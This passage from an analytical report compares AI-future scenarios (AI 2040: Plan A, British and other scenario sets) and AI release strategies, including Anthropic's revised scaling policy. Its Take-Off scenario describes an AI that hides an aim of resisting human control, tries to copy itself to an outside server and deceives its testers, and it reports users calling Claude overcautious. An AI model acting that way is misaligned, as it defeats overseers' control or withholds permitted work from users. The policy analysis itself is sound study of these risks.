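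One of the project's examples is the goal of beating China to AGI. Suppose the United States gets there a year ahead. Washington would then have to decide how to use that year. It could sabotage Chinese laboratories, sell China access, or simply grow richer until China catches up. People who recommend winning the race often haven't said which of these they want. Another example is making developers legally liable for harm. In *AI 2027*, liability might stop some risky public releases early on, but it would do little when OpenBrain is deciding in private whether to keep using Agent-4. The project accepts that liability could still help with other dangers, such as criminals misusing AI.

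The test changed the project's own plans. In its next storyline, the team wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had a superhuman coder. While writing it, they realised that the two countries would need equipment to check each other's compliance and that much of it did not exist, so they went back and added a crash programme to develop it. A short policy paper could easily have left that gap, because it does not have to put events in order.

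That storyline, *AI 2040: Plan A*, appeared in July 2026. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. Superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 in the story, but American and Chinese leaders delay it until 2040. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was for development to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. In the story, the American government makes only good choices, while every other country follows its own interests and cheats when it benefits from doing so.

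In Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Washington concludes after a series of alarming models in the late 2020s that it has lost control of events and cannot slow down alone. Washington proposes joint regulation to China, which accepts partly because it is losing the race and would prefer a tie. The two countries take control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. The project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a country that hid the rest would need more than a decade to turn them into a decisive advantage.

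Companies keep building better AI, but only up to a ceiling that both governments raise together. In the mid-2030s the governments hold the ceiling at about the level of the best human experts. For several years, many copies of the resulting systems work on making AI safe, inside data centres designed to contain them even if they are hostile. Around 2040, once everyone is confident that the AI is trustworthy, governments give it final control over things like nuclear weapons, while people keep control of ordinary policy. Superintelligence is built only after this handover.

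Plan A uses the delay for safety research, since delay alone does not necessarily improve the odds of a good outcome. It also gives three reasons not to wait much longer. Arms agreements tend to collapse, as the nuclear deal with Iran did after barely two years. Hidden chips become more dangerous with time. As chips and algorithms improve, someone will eventually be able to train a dangerous AI on equipment that a university could own, and inspectors could then no longer find every project.

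That last danger exposes a tension in the plan, which requires developers to publish their algorithms. In a discussion opened by the AI Futures Project, one reader objected that researchers might then find and spread a method efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted governments to restrict what researchers can publish. Kokotajlo replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, and said the plan also tries to slow algorithmic progress. Another participant noted that if only the two governments knew of such a method, each could secretly use it against the other. Publishing algorithms and restricting publication could therefore each break the agreement, though nobody knows whether such a method exists.

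### What the critics say about stories

The most serious objection to Plan A is political. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that a story cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. The United States and China may both fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead, who sets the ceiling and who inspects military sites. The Baruch Plan failed over much the same questions. The project tried to make China's consent believable, but it assumes that America acts wisely. Plan A therefore shows what a determined American government might achieve without explaining how the country would get one.

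Séb Krier, who used to work for the British government, objects to the whole genre. The project quotes him at length in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*. He thinks that stories fix their assumptions early, confuse what will happen with what should, and use detail to create "a false sense of coherence". He compares Plan A to a highly leveraged bet because it stacks one disputed assumption on another and then recommends drastic measures. He also fears that governments would misuse the systems for monitoring data centres.

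The economic passages give him some support. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, report that in Plan A the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. Alexander says each American receives a payment of $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, a 64-fold rise in two years. The project has published a model behind these numbers, but Krier thinks it assumes far too short a gap between AI that can do a task and robots that companies can legally and reliably use in place of workers. If he is right, the treaty might still work, but it would have to do so without that much wealth to share.

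The project's members concede that the format blurs prediction and recommendation, and wish they had done better. Their answer on coherence is stronger, because they often wrote ideas they liked into the story and found that they contradicted something else, as with the missing inspection equipment. Writing a story in detail can therefore remove contradictions, but a coherent story can still be false. The Chicago scientists who foresaw the nuclear arms race also gave a coherent account of American cities scattering to survive it, which never happened.

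Another complaint is that too many unlikely things happen in Plan A. Mowshowitz replies in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that a future in which nothing unlikely happened would be even less likely. This is true of the future as a whole, but it doesn't make any particular surprise probable.

Each added detail makes a story less probable but more persuasive, because people judge an event more likely when they can easily imagine it. Psychologists call this the *simulation heuristic*. The AI Futures Project mentions the effect in its essay on testing policies and calls anchoring on one story perhaps the biggest risk of writing one. The writers spent a year on the details, so they are as exposed to the effect as their readers. Vice President Vance has said that he read *AI 2027*, so these stories can reach people who can influence what happens. A policymaker who remembers the story's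 6–4 vote may prepare for a single dramatic choice and overlook many smaller ones made by several companies.

The project's remedy is to recommend policies that would also work in other plausible worlds, and to write more stories with different starting points and branches. A country could apply this to Plan A by asking which parts would be worth having even if China refused the treaty or progress were slow. A fixed date of 2040 for giving AI control over nuclear weapons fails this test, but equipment for checking what happens inside a data centre probably passes, since it would take a year or two to develop and would be useful under many agreements.

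## Sets of contrasting scenarios for testing policy

A government that worries about relying on one story of the future can use *scenario planning*, which means writing several stories that differ as much as possible and asking how its policy would fare in each. Practitioners claim only that a plan that holds up in several very different futures is safer than one that needs a particular future to come true. They don't predict which future will happen.

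### From nuclear war to the price of oil

Herman Kahn developed the method at RAND in the 1950s. Working for the US military, he wrote accounts of possible futures as if he were someone living in them, and controversially used these accounts to suggest that a country could win a nuclear war. Pierre Wack began similar work at the oil company Shell in 1971. At the time, most large companies planned for a single future in which present trends continued. Wack's team asked what the governments of oil-exporting countries would want, and described futures in which those governments held back supply and the price jumped.

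In October 1973 Arab producers imposed an embargo, and within months the price of oil had roughly quadrupled. Shell's planners had not predicted the war that set off the embargo, or its date. By Wack's later account, many managers had listened to the scenarios and carried on as before. The scenarios helped mainly after the shock, because managers who had already thought about such a world recognised it sooner. Shell's analysts later credited the method with making Shell the largest company in the world. Nobody can check that claim, because nobody can observe how Shell would have done if it had kept planning in the old way.

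### Thirty-two futures cut to five

Planners now build a set of scenarios from *critical uncertainties*, important factors that nobody can predict well. For the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), British officials began in 2023 with 27 uncertain factors and grouped them into five: how capable AI becomes, who controls and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. Some important developments seemed fairly certain, such as the best models continuing to improve for a few years, so the officials assumed them in every scenario.

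The officials then gave each uncertainty two extreme outcomes for 2030. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each make 32 combinations, too many to write up. The officials narrowed them down using *morphological analysis*, which means checking each outcome against every outcome of the other uncertainties and discarding combinations that make no sense. Ruling out a single pair, such as high capability with low use, would remove eight of the 32, so ruling out three pairs can remove more than half. Thirteen combinations remained. Experts voted for the five they found most varied and interesting, and the officials wrote those up in full. Because the vote favoured variety, the number of scenarios in which something happens doesn't indicate how likely it is.

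In June 2026 the Government Office for Science published a new edition with rewritten evidence. It made the loss of jobs a sixth uncertainty, separate from how widely people use AI, because the two can come apart. Six uncertainties would allow 64 combinations, but the Office revised its existing set and describes no new round of elimination. It scores each scenario from 1 to 5:

| Scenario | Capability | Open access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
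|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The ends of each scale are the limits of what the Office thought plausible for 2030, so even a capability score of 1 means AI well ahead of what existed in June 2026. In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028, AI share prices fall, and China gains on the United States by deploying existing systems. In Open Frontier, conflict in East Asia restricts the supply of chips, open-weight models nearly catch up with closed ones, and attackers benefit more from them than defenders do. In Augmented Growth, the hopeful scenario, dangerous incidents have led allied countries to adopt common safety standards, and most workers direct AI systems instead of losing their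 jobs to them. In Transformation Economy, two American companies hold nearly the whole market, and only half of the people AI displaces find new work.

In Take-Off, the race scenario, automated AI research sets off rapid self-improvement that takes the best systems past human experts in 2029. The leading American companies have joined a partnership with their government, and China has nationalised its AI industry. Each side fears that even a small lead could let the other blind its defences through cyberattacks, so both rush to deploy AI. Training has accidentally given the leading system a hidden aim of resisting human control, and a leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server. But every incident looks isolated and every repair seems to work, so officials who are afraid of falling behind dismiss the concerns and put the system in charge of critical services. People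 still approve its larger decisions, mostly without understanding them. A short outlook to 2040 mentions a war over chip supplies and AI attacks that could threaten human existence, but does not describe how either ends.

*AI 2027* reaches its catastrophe by a route similar to Take-Off's. In the British set, however, Take-Off is the only future with AI of the highest capability, and it also has the worst scores for security and cooperation, so an official whose policy fails there cannot tell whether the cause was the AI's power, the race or the AI's hidden aim. No future in the set combines equally powerful AI with cooperation between rivals, or with a race in which the AI follows instructions.

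### Putting a policy through the set

To test a policy, the Government Office for Science tells departments to ask of each scenario what would help or hinder it, who would gain or lose, and what they would have to start, stop or change now to keep it working. Suppose a department proposes that Britain rely on voluntary agreements to test the most capable models before companies release them. The scenarios contain enough detail to suggest what would happen:

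| Scenario | How voluntary testing would fare |
|---|---|
| Slow Burn | It works, but defences already contain most of the harm |
| Open Frontier | Many developers never sign, and users strip the safeguards from open-weight models |
| Augmented Growth | It works well, with allied standards behind it |
| Transformation Economy | Only two companies matter, but both are American, and access may depend on foreign policy |
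| Take-Off | Britain sees the best system months after Washington does, and the system deceives its testers |

The policy does well in two futures and badly in two, for different reasons. Better cyber defences would help in Open Frontier, where testing reaches too few models. They would do little in Take-Off, where testers need a way to detect hidden aims and a department that started looking for one in 2029 would be too late. The exercise replaces an argument about whether testing works with a list of the conditions it needs. The Office also asks departments to separate what they can do themselves from what requires persuading others, which here includes the order in which governments see a new American model.

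The Department of Health and Social Care rewrote the scenarios for its own field. It kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, extended each further into the future, and compared what they would mean for patients, staff and the care system. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators and people in the AI industry to check whether the results were believable. The department dropped the two slower futures because it treated highly capable AI as a certainty. That made the exercise easier to manage, but the department can no longer use it to identify which investments the health service would regret if progress slowed.

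The Office recommends two other exercises. In one, planners add a shock, such as the failure of safety checks that the government and the leading laboratories had agreed on, and see which future it makes more likely. In the other, *backcasting*, they choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. The report on a workshop at RAND (2025) warns that AI may change society so much that people cannot picture the future they are meant to start from. The organisers added a detailed historical perspective to make up for this.

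### Other sets, built for other questions

*The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, uses the same technique on a larger scale. Its researchers listed 25 factors and kept nine that they judged important and roughly independent. These included whether AI could make AI research at least three times as fast and whether any developer was a year ahead of the rest. Nine yes-or-no factors make 512 combinations. The researchers discarded the 128 that had an arms race between the United States and China but no automated AI research, because they thought neither government would then care enough to race.

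Such filters can contain large judgements that are easy to miss. The Centre for Future Generations left out futures in which powerful open-weight models cause no large-scale harm. It says it did so because misuse matters more for policy, not because harmless release is unlikely. A reader who judged likelihood by counting scenarios would conclude that publishing weights nearly always ends badly. Another rule excludes scenarios that combine a developer with a clear lead and a narrow American lead over China, unless there is a treaty. As worded, this also excludes a future in which the developer with the clear lead is Chinese.

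The Centre ended with five scenarios, called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, and gave each two endings, which makes it easier to see what one event changes. Both endings of Plateau share the same history until 2027, when a leading company completes an enormous training run. In one ending, the result disappoints, investors leave, and society gets time to adapt. In the other, the run succeeds, a rival publishes the weights of a similar model, outsiders break its safeguards within months, and automated hacking spreads. The first draft of Arms Race led to open conflict. After outside experts argued that states might be more careful, the Centre added an ending with a long, wary stand-off.

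RAND's researchers chose their scenarios by who gains. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, combined two kinds of race with four geopolitical outcomes of AGI:

| Outcome | Several developers in a close race | One developer leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains power | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
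| Its adversaries gain power | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| Development halts | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

For each scenario, Pavel and colleagues list the assumptions that would have to hold. The coalition of democracies comes out ahead, for instance, only if defensive uses of AGI keep pace with offensive ones and if America and Europe together keep the best chips from their rivals. A planner can watch for either assumption failing. Pavel and colleagues concede that the two dimensions affect each other, since cheaper training would bring in more developers and also make it harder for the United States to dominate. They include no separate scenario in which the United States and China both gain at everyone else's expense, reasoning that one of them will usually gain more, though this may be the most important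 case for governments such as Britain's or Canada's.

Canadian officials held an exercise in Ottawa on 26 March 2025 with about 30 people from the security services, research and industry. Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes five futures for 2030 built from three variables: how fast AI improves, whether people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier. Superintelligence exists in three of the five futures. The main danger is a war fought at machine speed if two or more rivals control it, global tyranny if only one does, and human extinction if nobody does.

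This arrangement separates dangers that the British set combines. A treaty between rivals might prevent the war but do nothing about the tyranny, and better methods of control would prevent extinction but leave the other two dangers in place. But the set is narrow, with little on jobs or public services. Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose the scenarios to highlight neglected risks, so the inclusion of superintelligence in three of the five is not evidence that it will exist by 2030.

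### What the 2023 set missed

We can check whether events stayed within the range of a set of scenarios, although we can't mark the set right or wrong like a forecast. In the Government Office for Science's first set, the lowest plausible capability for 2030 was a system that answered when called on, under human oversight. AI had exceeded that by early 2026. The Office reports that the length of software tasks AI could complete about half the time rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. One of the five scenarios, "AI Disappoints", had therefore become impossible, and officials who tested policies against it were preparing for AI less capable than what already existed. Slow publication made this worse, because the Office hurried to finish the work for a summit in November 2023 but didn't release it until April 2025.

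The first set of scenarios did include autonomous agents. In the scenarios, volunteers and engineers who have left the big laboratories to work on open models surprise everyone by releasing agents in the late 2020s. In fact, the big laboratories were selling agents years earlier, and Chinese companies took the lead in open-weight models.

The source of the danger also changed between the two sets, though less visibly. In 2023 the future in which anyone could obtain advanced AI scored worst for safety, while the one in which a few companies controlled it scored 4 out of 5. By 2026 the Office had merged these two futures into Take-Off, where access is tightly controlled and security scores 1. It also lowered the score for cooperation to reflect the race. An official who used only the 2023 set could reasonably have concluded that keeping powerful AI in few hands was the safe course. No scenario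 in that set scored above 3 for cooperation, so officials could not use it to see how a policy would do if countries worked together. The Office had deliberately left out favourable futures to challenge policymakers, and it added Augmented Growth in 2026 for balance.

The new lower bound on AI progress may not last much longer than the old one. In the two slower futures of the 2026 edition, AI surpasses experts in software, cybersecurity and optimisation but struggles to produce novel insights. It surpasses experts in mathematics only from the middle futures onward. Five months after publication, Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

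### Whether scenario work improves decisions

There is little evidence that scenarios improve policy, given how long they have been in use. About two-thirds of large organisations in one survey used them by 1983, yet most of the evidence for them is still anecdotes from Shell. Arie de Geus's team at Shell reviewed the practice in the early 1980s and found that scenarios often failed to change strategy, which it attributed mainly to how managers made decisions afterwards. The British government reports that its departments have widely used its first set of scenarios, which shows that there is demand for them but not that they improved policy.

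Experiments provide limited evidence that scenario exercises improve judgment. The management scholar Paul Schoemaker found in 1993 that people who worked through scenarios gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities, an improvement for the many who are overconfident. In 2013 Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found that management students who had done a scenario exercise were less influenced by how a choice was worded. Both studies measured how people think in a classroom, not how well a ministry performs over ten years.

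When Philip Tetlock asked political experts to imagine various futures in detail, each future came to seem more likely to them, until their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100 per cent. The effect was strongest among the open-minded experts, who were normally the better forecasters. Vivid scenarios can thus stop people from fixing on one future, but lead them to overestimate the chances of many. This is a good reason to keep scenario exercises separate from forecasting, and to be wary of any probability that someone gives straight after one.

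### Leaving out the probabilities

None of these sets includes likelihoods for its scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations considered including them but decided readers would do better to think about each future and the decisions leading to it.

Climate scientists have also argued about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. In 2000 the UN's climate panel published 40 scenarios of future emissions and declined to rank them by likelihood. Stephen Schneider objected that governments needed some idea of a disaster's probability to decide how much to spend on preventing it, and would guess if scientists gave them none. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that scientists derive probabilities from repeated measurements, but a society's future happens only once, so any probability would be an opinion that looked like a measurement. Defenders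 of scenarios also worry that once one future is rated most likely, planners forget the rest.

Schneider's point applies fully to Take-Off. Suppose a safeguard costs £1 billion, would save £20 billion in that future, and is useless in the others. It is worth buying only if Take-Off has more than a 5 per cent chance. An official without a probability estimate may treat the five scenarios as equally likely, which gives each a 20 per cent chance, and so buy the safeguard only because there happen to be five scenarios. Pavel and colleagues argue that even a small chance of an extreme outcome deserves a response, but some chances are too small to justify the expense, so the official still needs an estimate, though it can be rough. If every forecaster the official trusts says between 10 and 40 per cent, the safeguard is worth buying whichever of them is right.

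Scenario writers also judge how likely their scenarios are without giving numbers. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call a stall in AI progress unlikely. The Government Office for Science expects a few companies to keep dominating the frontier until 2030, which implies that Open Frontier, where many compete, is one of its less likely scenarios. Numerical probabilities would at least let others check these judgements later.

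The objection to false precision is strongest against giving a probability for a whole scenario, since no future will match Take-Off in every detail and nobody could say afterwards whether it had happened. It is much weaker against giving probabilities for signs that the world is moving towards that scenario. The Office already tells departments to decide what they would measure to see which future is approaching. Forecasters could estimate the probability that the US government takes a formal role in running the leading laboratories by 2028, or that the best American developers stop publishing their models' weights, and both answers would be known before the date when Take-Off begins.

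## Foreseeing what a way of releasing AI will do

A developer with a finished model has less time than a government, which can test its policy against several futures and then watch for signs of which one is approaching. The developer has to decide who gets the model and in what form, and every option depends on a prediction about how criminals, rivals, customers or governments will react. Enough time has now passed to check some of these predictions.

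### Changing course early and late

People can prevent a technology from doing harm only if they know about the harm while they can still change the technology. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* that this is rare. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, in a passage that *The pacing problem, the Collingridge dilemma, technological determinism* (2018) quotes. By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that this happens because people and institutions have adjusted to the technology and those who benefit from it resist controls.

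*Collingridge's dilemma* has exceptions. Doctors warned about leaded petrol when companies introduced it in the 1920s, so the harm was foreseeable, but the warning went unheeded. Governments eventually banned it, but the last country to sell it for cars stopped only in 2021.

In 1989 the economist W. Brian Arthur showed how small accidents can make a choice between technologies hard to reverse. In his model, customers arrive one at a time in random order and choose between technologies A and B. Some naturally prefer A and others B, and getting the preferred one is worth g to them. Each earlier customer of a technology adds r to its value, perhaps because more people write software for it. Once A's lead in customers exceeds g/r, even people who prefer B choose A, so everyone chooses A from then on.

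Suppose a lead of ten customers is enough to tip the market. If equal numbers of customers prefer A and B, the market tips after 100 customers on average, and either technology may win. If 60 per cent prefer A, B still wins about 2 per cent of the time, or 23 per cent if a lead of three is enough. The more customers gain from using what others use, the smaller the lead needed to tip the market, and the more likely they are to end up with the technology that most of them like less. Economists still argue about how often this has happened, and customers will leave if something far better appears.

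Drawing balls from an urn illustrates how the room for change shrinks. The urn starts with one red ball and one black one. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. The share of red balls eventually settles, and at the start it is equally likely to settle anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent. The table covers the case in which half the balls are red at each stage.

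| Draws so far | Final share of red (95% probability) | Effect of adding one red ball on the expected final share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 to 97.5% | 17 percentage points |
| 10 | 23 to 77% | 4 points |
| 100 | 40 to 60% | 0.5 points |
| 1,000 | 47 to 53% | 0.05 points |

Someone who waits for a thousand draws can predict the outcome to within about three percentage points, but they would then have to add 501 red balls to have the same effect as adding one at the start. A real planner is worse off because they may not know early on which colour to add.

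This may be truer of AI as a whole than of any single company's model. Anthropic (2026) has announced that the accounting firm KPMG will give all of its more than 276,000 employees access to Claude. A firm that reorganises its work around AI will not easily go back, but it could change supplier. Pearl (2026), in *Anthropic, Seen by Users as 'Sabotaging' Work, Argues It's Just 'Overcaution'*, describes a dissatisfied user, Pietro Schirano, who built a tool that passes Claude's work to rival models.

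### Staged release

A developer that releases a model in stages hopes to learn about its effects while it can still hold back the rest. OpenAI tried this in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs. According to OpenAI's report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company feared that people would use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abuse on social media. It released four versions over nine months, the smallest in February, a larger one in May and the two largest after that. OpenAI wanted the time to test the model for bias, prepare for misuse and let society get used to such models, according to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021).

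OpenAI found "minimal evidence of misuse", which was one of its reasons for releasing the two largest versions of GPT-2. That result has at least four possible explanations. The fears may have been exaggerated, GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth misusing, the delay may have prevented misuse, or people may have misused the model without OpenAI noticing. The record of one release is not enough to tell which of these are correct.

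OpenAI later took the first view. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* presents the episode as an example of outsized caution, which the company attributes to its old belief that AGI would arrive in one sudden jump. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that Miles Brundage, who used to lead OpenAI's policy research, disputes this history and says the release of GPT-2 was already gradual. Brundage is right about the sequence of events. Caution that proves unnecessary may still have been sensible when nobody knew what the model would do.

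Staged release also fails if the model's weights leak early. In 2022 Stability AI gave people hosted access to its image generator, Stable Diffusion, ahead of a planned release of the weights. The weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The same paper estimates that serious research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. Even without a leak, outside testers who depend on the developer for early access have a reason to understate problems, so *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* suggests that a neutral board should choose them.

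Anthropic's restricted release of 2026 had a narrower aim, which was to let defenders find and fix flaws in software before attackers had an equally good tool. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that the company had its first Mythos-class models in February but let only a small group of partners working on cyber defence use them until June, when it had stronger safeguards. Restricting a release in this way works only until attackers can get such a tool elsewhere. In October Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, so a longer delay could have given defenders at most about eight months' head start over users of GLM-5.3.

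How much a head start helps defenders depends on how fast they fix flaws. If they fix a tenth of the remaining flaws each month, 66 per cent are left after four months (0.9⁴) and 43 per cent after eight. The delay also reduces the developer's lead over its rivals. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In the game models, a leader needs its lead to take precautions later, and the months used for the delay are no longer available for that.

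### Gradual public release

OpenAI argues that releasing a steady series of ever better models is safer because it makes the transition to AGI gradual rather than sudden. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it expects people and governments to use the time to understand the systems, adapt the economy and write regulations while mistakes still do little harm. The developer also learns from each system how to make the next one safer.

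*OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, objects that this argument doesn't justify doing research at full speed, because a developer that took it seriously would wait after each release until society had adapted.

Frequent releases can make change both smoother and faster. Suppose that AI's abilities, by some measure, double every six months. If a developer releases a model every three months, each is about 1.4 times as capable as the last. If it waits two years, the next model is 16 times as capable. But suppose that frequent releases also attract investors and alarm rivals, so that abilities double every four months. Each three-month jump is still small, at about 1.7 times, but AI a thousand times as capable as today's arrives in 40 months instead of 60, which leaves people a third less time to prepare for it.

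People who raise this objection usually cite the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Google's managers reportedly declared a "code red" within weeks, and the company announced its own chatbot the following February. Google already had similar technology, so the release probably had more effect on when Google competed than on whether it competed at all.

Governments have done less with the time than OpenAI hoped. California, New York and the European Union now require the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. But in February 2026 Anthropic judged that governments had acted slowly despite three years of rapid AI progress, and that American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Visible progress can evidently make a government want to win the AI race as well as regulate AI.

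Learning from each model has also proved harder than the argument assumes. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether AI helps people with dangerous biology. The results were ambiguous, partly because stronger models come out before such long studies finish. This is Collingridge's dilemma on a scale of months, because by the time a company understands what a model does, it can no longer easily hold the model back. Releasing models more often makes this problem worse unless the studies also get faster.

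### Open release

A company that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back, so it has to predict the model's effects correctly the first time. Suppose that a model causes £1 billion of harm a year and that people take six months to notice. If it runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can shut it down at that point, after £500 million of harm. If anyone can download it and defences take five years to catch up, the harm reaches £5 billion.

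Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, argues that the effects of openness change over time and depend on what a developer is open about. Bostrom expects mostly benefits in the short run. One example is BERT, a language model Google published in 2018. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* suggests that people could adapt BERT's multilingual version to languages with too little text to train a model from scratch.

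The long-run effects of openness are less clear. Openness about safety methods and a developer's goals still looks beneficial. Openness about source code and science could tighten the race just as advanced AI arrives, to the point where no developer can win while using a safety method that takes extra time or reduces performance. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, for example, halving a 93-day lead raises the chance of disaster from 22 to about 61 per cent if full safety takes four months of extra work and the rivals are fully hostile.

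Bostrom adds that whether openness is good may depend on whose welfare counts. Openness that speeds up AI could be good for people alive today, many of whom would otherwise die before AI's main benefits arrived. Someone who gives future generations equal weight would accept a long delay for a small gain in safety. People who agree on every consequence of publishing a model could therefore still disagree about whether to publish it.

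In 2026 the tightening works differently than Bostrom's abstract suggests, because the leading American companies keep their best weights private and most of the companies that publish theirs are behind them. A company that had been a year behind could download the best open-weight model and have a system only about three months behind, though it would still need chips and skilled staff to build the next one. The leader's margin over its nearest rival stays the same, but more companies are now close behind it, and in most of the game models adding competitors increases the danger.

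Developers can detect misuse more easily when they host a model than when people download it. Constantin reports that Amodei says Anthropic has seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons, which it could do because requests pass through its servers. Moonshot cannot see what people do with a downloaded copy of Kimi, so a lack of reported misuse is weak evidence that open models are not being misused.

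Tests before release do not reliably show what a release will do. Anthropic found that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. It could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high either. It added safeguards anyway. A developer of open weights that gets the same ambiguous result can add safeguards too, but users can remove them, and the developer cannot tighten them after release when better evidence comes in.

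### Staying at the frontier to influence it

Anthropic's strategy depends on a prediction that a careful company can make its competitors more careful. In November 2026 Amodei described three ways this could happen. Competitors could adopt safety techniques that the careful company publishes, they would have to match its good practices to attract the best staff, and its public analyses of risk would help outsiders supervise the whole industry. Amodei tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies nearly always become more interested in that practice. This is plausible, but he has more reason than anyone else to believe it.

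Part of this prediction has a better record. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set thresholds of dangerous capability and promised stricter safeguards for models that crossed them. When it replaced the policy in February 2026, it compared its original hopes with what had happened:

| Hope in 2023 | Anthropic's verdict in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The policy would push Anthropic to build stronger safeguards | It did, including filters against help with chemical and biological weapons |
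| Other companies would adopt similar policies | OpenAI and Google DeepMind did within months |
| Crossing a threshold would create agreement about the danger | Mostly failed, because tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed it |
| Governments would help with safeguards too demanding for one company | Not so far |

Anthropic correctly predicted what it and its competitors would do but was wrong about how evidence and politics would develop, and its original policy depended on both predictions. Anthropic had described that policy as a commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards, which implied that it would pause if its safeguards fell short. The new version drops that commitment. Anthropic now argues that a company that paused alone would fall behind less careful ones and lose its ability to do safety research.

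In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund point out that the earlier commitment was weaker than it looked. From the second version on, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They also agree with Anthropic that if reaching a threshold is burdensome, the company has a reason to deny having reached it. But they worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that some of the 11 other companies with similar policies will weaken theirs.

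The new policy also changes what Anthropic promises by default. Anthropic used to promise strong future safeguards and reserve the right to relax them if other companies did not follow. It now promises weaker safeguards and will add the stronger ones if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. If every company adopted that rule and none had a clear lead, no company would be the first to add the stronger safeguards. Williams and Freund nevertheless came to see the change more favourably, because they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not have kept, and because Anthropic will now publish regular reports on its overall risk.

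On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, launched *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, notes that the signatories rarely agree about AI and include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the physicist Max Tegmark and people who want AI built as fast as possible. The organisers accuse Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while presenting it to investors as an advantage, of dropping its commitments to pause, and of lobbying to weaken safety bills.

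Nate Soares, who signed it, made a more philosophical objection the next day in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He says he isn't sure whether it is right for someone to build something that threatens everyone because they expect to do it more safely than their competitors, but he is sure that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to try to change the circumstances that make it seem necessary.

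Ten days after the statement, an Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision. This restates the strategy and answers none of the three charges. Amodei had given a fuller defence in October, in reply to a different critic. He listed nine decisions, including the delay of Mythos, that he said had cost Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. These decisions are evidence that the company will give up some money for safety, but its strategy requires more than that.

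Amodei claims that the overall risk is lower than it would be if Anthropic did not exist. Nobody can observe that other world, so judging the claim requires estimates of how the company changes the risk. Suppose a careful company would have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it reached superintelligence first, and its rivals 20 per cent. Without the company, the risk is 20 per cent. If the company enters and has a 30 per cent chance of being first, the risk falls to 17 per cent (0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 20). If its example also leads its rivals to reduce their risk to 16 per cent, the total falls to about 14 per cent. But if its presence speeds up the race enough to multiply everyone's risk by more than about 1.4, the total rises above the original 20 per cent.

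The spread of safety policies suggests that rivals copy Anthropic, though publishing a policy does not necessarily make a model much safer. Amodei gives no figure for how much Anthropic accelerates the field. Such a figure could decide the argument, but the two sides mostly discuss the company's sincerity.

### Keeping the strongest models inside

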